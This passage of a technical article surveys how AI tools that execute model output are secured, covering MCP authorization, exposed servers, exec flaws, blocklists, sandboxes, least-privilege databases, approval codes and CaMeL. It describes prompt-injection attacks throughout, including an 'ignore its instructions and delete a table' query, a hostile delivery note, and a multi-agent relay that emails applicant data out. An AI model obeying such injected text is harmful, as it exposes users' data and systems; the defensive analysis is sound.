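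A tool that requires a login can still fail to check what each user is allowed to do. Open WebUI 0.3.8 didn't check whether a caller was an administrator before listing everyone's uploaded files, so any user could read or delete them (CVE-2024-7043). It also gave working tokens to users whose accounts an administrator hadn't yet approved (CVE-2024-7049). A test that tried each route without credentials would have missed both flaws.

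Permissions can't enforce different rights for users whose code runs in the same process as the permission check. In the job runner, `exec` runs an engineer's code inside the server, where it can read `ROLES` and take any colleague's token. The manager's restriction still holds, but anyone who can run code there is in effect an administrator, regardless of their assigned role.

### What the MCP standard requires

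A company that offers the job runner's functions to AI agents through MCP would find most of these measures in the standard, with different degrees of force. The current version came out on 28 July 2026, as Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced. Two parts of it matter here, the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), on connections over a network, and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026):

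| Rule for a server that clients reach over HTTP | Force |
|---|---|
| Check the Origin header on every connection | Required |
| Listen only on localhost when running locally | Recommended |
| Authenticate all connections | Recommended |
| Support the standard's authorization scheme | Optional |
| With that scheme, reject tokens issued for other servers | Required |
| With that scheme, name the permission that a refused caller lacks | Recommended |

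The authorization scheme uses OAuth, a standard in which a person signs in at a separate login service and the application receives a temporary token instead of the password. The token includes scopes, which are labels for permissions such as reading files, and identifies the server it is for. If servers didn't check that a token was meant for them, someone who ran one MCP server could try its users' tokens on another.

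The scheme doesn't apply to stdio servers, which take any credentials they need from their environment. Optional authorization also makes sense for servers that offer only public information, but it lets servers with a command shell go without authorization too.

Even a server that follows every rule in the MCP authorization standard must decide for itself whether to allow a particular request. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) gives the example of a valid token that grants permission to write files but doesn't establish whether this agent should write to this particular path. WorkOS sells login services, so it benefits if the remaining work looks hard, but its reading of the standard is accurate on this point.

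### How many servers follow it

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,973 live servers, found through two search engines and each confirmed with an MCP handshake. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or API key.

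Most of the open servers the researchers looked at more closely were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one was a company's customer database that its owner meant for internal use. Anybody who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

The researchers could test 119 of the OAuth servers from start to finish, and every one had at least one flaw in how it used OAuth. They found 325 flaws in total. The most common kind, which affected 96.6% of these servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar application sign itself up with the login service. The team tested only servers that had this feature, so the percentage doesn't represent OAuth servers in general. The current version of the standard discourages dynamic client registration in favour of a newer method.

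Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, not 40.55%, because a server without OAuth may still require a fixed token. The remaining gap could arise because the two studies found servers in different ways and because servers that admit strangers are easier to test. Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls, the cases where an optional login is hardest to justify. One server can offer many such tools, so the number of affected servers is probably smaller.

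### Do defaults matter more than warnings?

The history of MCP's own libraries, which developers use to build MCP servers, suggests that written rules and advice aren't enough. The TypeScript library included protection against DNS rebinding, but it was off by default to avoid breaking existing programs. A comment in the instructions told people who ran a server locally to turn it on. Despite this advice and a rule in the standard, the maintainers concluded that they had to change the code. Version 1.24.0 turned the protection on by default for servers on localhost, according to PolicyLayer. The Python and Go libraries got the same change, according to Mondoo's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f* and *GHSA-xw59-hvm2-8pj6*.

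MCP Inspector made a similar change. In version 0.14.1, a developer could make the proxy listen on all addresses with an ordinary setting, and the instructions warned against doing so on an untrusted network. The current version won't start with the proxy listening on all addresses unless the developer also sets `DANGEROUSLY_BIND_ALL_INTERFACES`. Because a container has to listen on all addresses to be reachable, the official container image sets this option itself, so its users don't have to type a name that warns of the danger.

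These records show what maintainers decided, but they don't count the servers that became safer. Older software has a longer history of such changes. MongoDB, a database, has listened only on localhost by default since version 3.6 in 2017, after attackers had wiped tens of thousands of open installations and left ransom notes. Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies run on their own data, has required a login by default, with a generated password, since version 8.0 in 2022. A new default doesn't alter a server that is already running, so a fair test of either change would compare new installations from before and after it. A count of open databases by year mixes new installations with older ones.

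The comparisons for AI tools are between different products at a single point in time, such as Ollama and Open WebUI. These products also differ in who uses them and why, so the default can't explain the whole difference between them. Jupyter, which has a token by default, is better evidence because none of its file or session functions responded to requests from strangers in the census.

The kind of default also matters, because an operator who wants to share a tool has to remove a loopback restriction but can leave a login on. Large numbers of Ollama servers are on the internet despite its loopback default. By this reasoning, Elasticsearch's change should protect more people than MongoDB's, since an operator who opens MongoDB to a network still has to remember to turn on its access control.

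### What maintainers object to

The most practical objection to adding a login is that it can disrupt existing use. Scripts that worked before get a 401 error, and people who never had a password can't get in, as could happen with Langflow 1.13.0. The developers of MCP Toolbox for Databases took this objection seriously. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624*, version 0.25.0 let operators list the permitted hosts, but it still permitted all hosts by default and printed a warning at start-up. Existing installations kept working, but operators who ignored the warning remained exposed.

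The TypeScript library's change is a better compromise. A server on localhost has only a few legitimate names, so the library can fill in the list of allowed names itself and break very little. It can't do this for a server on the internet, whose name only the operator knows. MCP Inspector lets developers set the token in advance, so scripts can send the same one each time.

Inconvenience is a weaker objection to requiring a login, because most of it can be avoided. MCP Inspector used to open the browser automatically. The 2025 fix turned this off whenever the login token was required, so developers had to copy a link. A later version opened the browser again with the token already in the link, so people no longer needed extra steps to log in, though programs still did.

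A more serious concern is Anyscale's worry that a password on one of Ray's interfaces might give operators false assurance. The flaws in all 119 OAuth servers give this some support, since their operators presumably thought the login worked. But this is a reason to keep the network restrictions after adding a login rather than leave out the login, because finding a flaw in an OAuth server takes an attacker more work than simply connecting.

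Lumelsky argues that maintainers who prefer to document the danger are making users responsible for reading the documentation. The attacks on Ray, which his company investigated, are strong evidence that many users don't read it.

### Why model output gets past all of this

Every check in the repaired job runner examines an incoming request. The table assistant could have all of these checks, with a role for each employee and a firewall in front, and the attack in the customer's delivery note would still work, because the note is already in `orders.csv` when an employee asks for the month's total. The employee's request comes from the right network and the right page, has a valid token, and is one the employee is allowed to make.

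No `before_request` function checks the model's reply, because the reply comes back over the same connection the table assistant used to send its request. The program then passes the reply to `exec`, which runs it with the server's permissions rather than the employee's.

MCP Inspector had a flaw of this kind after it began requiring a token, though no model was involved. When a developer connected it to a remote MCP server, that server could send back a web address for the next step of a login. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58444* (2025) explains that a malicious server could hide a script in the address. The script ran inside the Inspector's own page, where it could make the proxy run commands on the developer's machine. The token didn't prevent this because the developer had started the tool, held the token and chosen to connect. Version 0.16.6 fixed the flaw by checking the address before using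 it.

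## How can a tool run or use model output safely?

The table assistant's developer could stop running general code, let the model choose only among prepared operations, run the code in isolation, limit what the code can access, or have a person approve each action. The earlier options generally give stronger protection, but the strongest also remove the most features, which is why many tools need to combine several of the weaker ones.

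### Removing general execution

LangChain's LLMMathChain answered arithmetic questions by having a model turn them into Python and then running the code with `exec`. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) scores the resulting flaw 9.8 and lists versions up to 0.0.131 as affected. A calculator needs only numbers and a few operations, so honest users didn't need most of what `exec` could do.

LangChain replaced `exec` with NumExpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. Safety, which keeps a database of flaws in software packages, lists the fix in version 0.0.142. But Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that NumExpr passed the expression to Python's `eval`, so an attacker who could influence the expression could still run code. According to GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023), LangChain released a patch in version 0.0.308, and NumExpr is an optional dependency. Keeping NumExpr optional protects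 only people who never install it.

NumExpr 2.8.5 kept the call to `eval` but first searched each expression for patterns that arithmetic shouldn't need. McLeod (2023), in *ANN*, reports that this filter wrongly blocked numbers in scientific notation and some variables used by pandas, a popular data library. Version 2.8.6 let users turn the filter off, and 2.8.7 loosened its rules.

A developer who needs only arithmetic can avoid `eval` completely:

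```python
OPERATIONS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
              ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

def calculate(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPERATIONS:
        left, right = calculate(node.left), calculate(node.right)
        return OPERATIONS[type(node.op)](left, right)
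    raise ValueError("not allowed")

if len(text) > 200:
    raise ValueError("too long")
answer = calculate(ast.parse(text, mode="eval").body)
```

`ast.parse` turns the model's text into a syntax tree without running it. `calculate` then works through the tree and does the arithmetic itself. If the text contains a function call, `calculate` raises an error, because it has no code for calling functions.

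The drawback is that the developer has to add every feature by hand. This version doesn't even accept negative numbers, because Python treats the minus sign as a separate operation. It leaves out powers on purpose, because an expression of a few characters can produce a number too large for the computer's memory. A small risk remains that the model will write the wrong sum.

### Why lists of forbidden words fail

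Developers who want a model to keep writing ordinary Python often try to block the dangerous parts. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, by Shen, Dai and colleagues, describes what happened when developers tried this with PALChain, a LangChain component that ran model-written Python to solve logic and arithmetic problems.

PALChain at first ran the code unchecked. After researchers reported this, LangChain's developers made it reject imports and several functions that can run commands. Researchers found another function missing from the list, so the developers added it. Researchers then got around the list by following the links between Python objects, as Reiner did with LoLLMs. The developers blocked the names of those links too, but there were still other ways around the filter. One developer concluded that such filters are "impossible to guarantee", and LangChain settled for keeping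 the component in a separate package of experimental code.

Even a careful developer would struggle to write a filter that catches everything harmful. A general-purpose language has many ways to do the same thing, and a program can assemble a function's name while it runs, so the name may never appear in the text that the filter checks. Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory, also implies that no checker can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will do some forbidden thing. Any filter must therefore let some harmful programs through or reject some harmless ones.

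A blocklist accepts whatever its developer didn't think of, so its mistakes tend to let attacks through. Mistakes in an allowlist, which rejects anything not listed, tend to break legitimate uses, and users will report those. `calculate` is a small allowlist, and the repaired filter in Semantic Kernel relies on allowlists too. An allowlist can still fail if it permits an operation that is too powerful. For example, one that permitted only NumExpr's evaluation function would have looked strict but still let the model's text reach `eval`.

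Filtering prompts is even less reliable than filtering code. Liu and colleagues point out that many different prompts can make a model write the same program, so a developer can't list them all.

### Fixed operations with checked arguments

Many tools don't need the model to write code at all. To answer questions about a company's sales, a developer can write the database queries in advance and let the model fill in a few values:

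```python
REGIONS = {"north", "south", "east", "west"}

def sales_total(region, year):
    if region not in REGIONS or year not in range(2015, 2027):
        raise ValueError("not allowed")
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT sum(quantity * price) FROM sales"
        " WHERE region = %s AND year = %s", (region, year))
```

The model receives the function's name and a description of its parameters, and returns a region and a year. Each `%s` is a placeholder for a value. The database library treats the values as data, so they can't become part of the query.

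A type check alone wasn't enough to protect Semantic Kernel's hotel agent, because it accepted any string as a city. `sales_total` accepts only four regions, and even without that check, any other string would be harmless as SQL.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that takes the same approach. The researchers describe ways to restrict an agent's actions so that it can't carry out arbitrary tasks, and argue that the added security is worth the lost flexibility. Shen and colleagues similarly advise developers to split a general code tool into narrower ones, such as separate tools for fetching, processing and charting data.

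However, employees can ask only the questions the developer prepared for, and the model can still choose the wrong operation or value. A wrong choice matters little for `sales_total`, but more for a function that emails a report, because a correctly formatted address can belong to an attacker.

Some model output goes to other software only as text, and the right protection depends on where it goes. A web page should escape special characters so the browser displays a script instead of running it. A program that opens a file should check the path's true location, as Semantic Kernel now does. A tool that starts another program should pass the arguments as a list, without a shell that could interpret them as commands.

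A chat page also has to limit where it loads images from. An injected instruction could make the model put confidential data into an image's web address, and the reader's browser would send the data to that address when it tried to load the image. A firewall around the server wouldn't stop this, because the request comes from the reader's computer.

### Running the code in isolation

Some tools have to run generated code because nobody can prepare every chart or analysis in advance. They can run this code in a sandbox. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, especially whether they share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs make requests to the kernel, known as system calls, to open files or use the network. If untrusted code can make system calls directly to the host's kernel, a flaw in the kernel may let that code escape the sandbox.

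| Sandbox | What the code shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process with limits | The kernel, and any files or connections the limits allow | Many settings to get right |
| Container | The kernel | An image to build and maintain |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel, reached through a substitute | Slower system calls, and some programs don't work |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, through a hypervisor | More memory and a slower start |
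| WebAssembly | The process that runs it, and any functions the developer provides | Many libraries need adapting |

The simplest option is to run the code in a separate process under an account with few rights. The operating system can limit the process's memory and running time and block some system calls. A container also gives the code its own view of the files, network and running programs, which makes it easier to hide the rest of the machine.

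gVisor is an open-source program from Google that runs between a container and the host's kernel. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of calls to the real kernel. A virtual machine has a complete kernel of its own. To escape, an attacker usually needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that provides the virtual hardware.

WebAssembly is an instruction format first designed for web browsers. The software that runs it confines each program to its own block of memory and gives it no access to files or the network, except through functions the developer supplies. To run Python this way, a developer needs a Python interpreter built for WebAssembly, and libraries with compiled parts must also be built for it.

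A virtual machine or gVisor is a sensible choice for a service that runs code for strangers. An ordinary container may be enough for code that makes charts for employees, if the machine it runs on holds nothing else of value. WebAssembly is harder to rank because its safety depends on different software and on which functions the developer supplies.

Code can also escape a sandbox without a flaw in the kernel or hypervisor. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions escapes through configuration mistakes and interpreter features. For example, if code in a container can send commands to Docker, it can usually take over the host. Helper functions that move files in and out of the sandbox need the same care as the sandbox itself, as Semantic Kernel's download function showed.

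Developers have several objections to sandboxes. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that traditional ones were too large for lightweight applications and that strict limits might break a framework's features. Lighter virtual machines and WebAssembly have weakened the objection about size. Shen and colleagues add that a service with millions of users can't start a new container for every session. Reusing containers saves time, but one user's code may then find files another user left behind. A container also doesn't help if the code is meant to change something outside the container, such as a database.

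One Langflow developer rejected sandboxes altogether, saying there were too many ways to escape them and that administrators should instead not let clients run code. This is a good argument against restrictions inside the Python interpreter, which researchers have broken repeatedly, but a much less convincing one against virtual machines.

### Leaving little to steal or damage

Even code that can't escape the sandbox can misuse anything the developer puts in there with it. A chart program needs the rows it will plot, but not a database password, the model service's key or an internet connection.

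The tool can run the database query outside the sandbox and pass in only the resulting rows. It should also start the code with no environment variables, which are named settings that a new process normally inherits from the program that starts it. Many AI tools keep their service keys in these variables.

Blocking outgoing connections makes it harder for code to send stolen data out, though the code can still include the data in the answer. The block should also cover DNS lookups, because an attacker can hide data in the domain name being looked up. If the code has to install packages, the operator can allow connections only to one approved package server.

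For databases, the most useful limit is an account that can read only what the task requires. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an operator could set one up like this:

```sql
CREATE VIEW sales AS
  SELECT year, region, product, quantity, price FROM orders;
CREATE ROLE assistant LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON sales TO assistant;
```

A view is a saved query that behaves like a table. The `assistant` account can read these five columns but not the rest of `orders`, and it can't change or delete the company's records. The database enforces these limits on every query, however the model words it.

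Some database settings are less reliable. PostgreSQL lets an operator give an account a time limit for queries, but a query can change that limit for its own session. The program that sends the queries should therefore cancel slow ones itself.

### Asking a person to approve

A tool can also ask someone to approve an action before taking it. This works best for rare and serious actions, such as deleting records or emailing a customer. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, warns that people who are constantly asked for approval may start to say yes to everything. He notes that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

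The tool should also tell the person what the program will do. Most people can judge a message saying that it will delete 4,812 orders, even though few can judge a page of generated Python. The tool has to ask before running any of the code, which Langflow's assistant failed to do.

An attacker might also change an action after someone has approved it. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, prevent this by tying each approval to one exact request. In their system, configured rules approve or reject requests, and a user can confirm risky ones. A trusted program outside the agent writes out the request's details in a fixed form and computes a short code from them:

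```
code = HMAC-SHA256(secret key, action + caller + session + inputs + context)
```

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that produces a code nobody can forge without the key. Before acting, a separate program recomputes the code from the request it received. If the agent got approval to send an invoice to a manager and then changed the recipient, the codes wouldn't match and the program would refuse. It also refuses approvals that are too old or already used.

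Ma and Schmid tested the whole system on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with injected instructions. With GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, the system reduced the share of successful attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%. The share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. The system can't correct a bad rule, so actions that the rules wrongly allow still go ahead.

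### A sales database, one layer at a time

Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in a LlamaIndex component that answers questions about a database (CVE-2024-23751). The component gives a model the question and a description of the tables, then runs the SQL in the reply. A question about total sales per product leads to a harmless query. But a user can tell the model to ignore its instructions and delete a table, and the component will run the resulting SQL too.

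Suppose a company offers its sales staff a similar service. The database holds orders with customers' delivery notes, customers' contact details and the commission each employee earns. The service connects with the database owner's account. After each query, the model reads the resulting rows and can write another query, so text in a row can influence what it does next. The company adds protections one by one and keeps the earlier ones in place:

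| Layer added | What a hostile query can still do |
|---|---|
| None | Delete, change or read everything, for anyone who can connect |
| Login | The same, for an employee or for a customer whose note the model reads |
| Read-only account | Read every table, including contact details and commissions |
| Access only to the `sales` view | Read all sales figures or overload the database |
| Limits on time and rows, enforced by the service | Read figures for regions the employee shouldn't see |
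| The employee's own database permissions | Give a wrong total for data the employee may see |
| Prepared queries only | Use the wrong prepared query or the wrong year |

The login keeps strangers out, but it doesn't stop the attack through a delivery note. The service sends every query from its own account, so the database can't distinguish a query prompted by an employee from one caused by a customer's note or a mistake by the model. The LlamaIndex component would have the same problem behind a login, because any user allowed to ask it a question could ask it to delete a table.

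The view hides confidential columns and also leaves out delivery notes and all other text that customers write, so a customer can no longer use the database to put instructions in the prompt. But this also means employees can't ask what customers complain about. If the company later adds the notes to the view, customers will be able to influence the model again, though any resulting queries still won't be able to change records.

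To apply an employee's permissions, the service should log in to the database with an account that has only those permissions. If it logged in with a more powerful account and then switched to the employee's role, a hostile query might switch back.

These limits apply only to SQL. If the service also draws charts by running the model's Python with `exec`, that code could find the service's other passwords and use them to connect to the database, so it needs to run in a sandbox. To help employees notice wrong totals, the service can show which region, dates and products each answer covers.

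### How developers have repaired such flaws

The study by Shen and colleagues, presented at the software engineering conference ASE in 2025, also looked at how developers choose between these remedies. The researchers collected 221 vulnerabilities in 50 popular agent applications from CVE records, security advisories and GitHub discussions. The most common cause, with 52 cases, was a tool using a model's output as its arguments without proper checks.

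Developers tried to repair 159 of the 221 flaws. Attackers could no longer exploit 104 of these, but they could still exploit 43. They could exploit the other 12 only if an operator configured the application badly. The researchers count those 12 as successful repairs, which gives a success rate of 73%. Counting them as failures gives 65%.

The most common remedy was filtering, used in 93 cases. Developers replaced the unsafe code with a safer implementation in 34 cases, published a warning in 25, removed the feature in 13, moved it to an experimental package in 12 and isolated it in only two. Some repairs combined several of these remedies.

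Of the 43 failed repairs, 24 used filters that attackers could get around, and 17 relied only on warnings or experimental packages. But most of the 93 repairs that used filtering worked. Many flaws in the study involved file paths or web pages, where a developer can define safe input much more precisely than for a Python program.

Some developers thought a complete repair would limit their tools too much. MetaGPT, an agent application that writes software, has to run that software to test it. One of its developers defended leaving a code execution flaw in place as a trade-off between security and functionality. Shen and colleagues explain that a user might legitimately ask for a clean-up program, which has to delete files when MetaGPT tests it. This is a good argument against a strict allowlist, but a sandbox would still work because the program could delete files from a disposable copy.

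LlamaIndex's developers argued that turning questions into SQL will always be open to abuse. Much like LangChain's developers, they left application developers responsible for using the feature safely. LlamaIndex could still make a read-only database account the default.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach lets an agent use many tools but prevents the text it reads from determining what it does. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It builds on an earlier idea by Willison, who explains CaMeL using a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder.

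CaMeL uses a planning model and a reading model. The planning model sees the user's request but not the email, and it writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, asks the reading model for Bob's address and sends the reminder. The reading model sees the email but can't use any tools. Instructions hidden in the email can't add a step to the program because it is complete before the email is fetched.

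The email could still make the reading model return an attacker's address. To prevent this, CaMeL runs the program with its own interpreter, which works through the syntax tree much as `calculate` does. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks rules before every action. A rule might allow messages to known addresses and have the interpreter ask the user about any others. Someone has to write and maintain these rules, which Willison considers a serious burden for ordinary users.

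*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a larger cost on 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment, in which one agent delegates work to four others:

| Model | Completed without CaMeL | Completed with CaMeL | Loss in percentage points |
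|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 43.8 |

The average loss was 21.6 points. Most failures happened because CaMeL plans before it sees any data. It can follow only the steps and alternatives already in its program, so it can't add a step when a result shows that one is needed, as an ordinary agent can.

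Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the performance loss tends to shrink as models improve, but the evidence is mixed, because Claude Fable 5 lost more than GPT-4.1 did. Their figures also leave out part of the loss, since they ran CaMeL without any rules about where data may go. Garby, Gordon and Sands report in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that turning on such rules halved CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

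CaMeL also protects only one agent at a time, which isn't enough when agents pass messages to each other. In one demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues hid an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a group of agents to send a coworker a summary of the applicants. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both treated the hidden instruction as untrusted data. But the coordinator copied it into a message to a third agent, whose job was to send notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

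Their solution is to send instructions and untrusted data separately, so the data never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent used it alone, and in none with the separate channels. The researchers caution that attackers who adapt to a defence may do better than the benchmark's prepared attacks. On the equipment tasks, the separate channels lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average.

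Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can also fail to mark a result as confidential when a program reveals a secret by skipping a step. They designed a small programming language for agents that labels every value, and they have a computer-checked proof that it keeps labelled data from influencing results it shouldn't. With its checks always on, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL did without its rules.

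*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) enforces similar limits through a programming language's type system, which lets the agent react to results as it works. The agent completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL did. The benchmark counted one attack as successful, but only because the agent quoted hotel reviews that named the attacker's hotel, and it still booked the hotel the user wanted.

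Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they can't know what will appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with many alternatives, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. Agents using this method kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add steps to the program but could influence which alternative the agent followed. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and opened the attacker's website.
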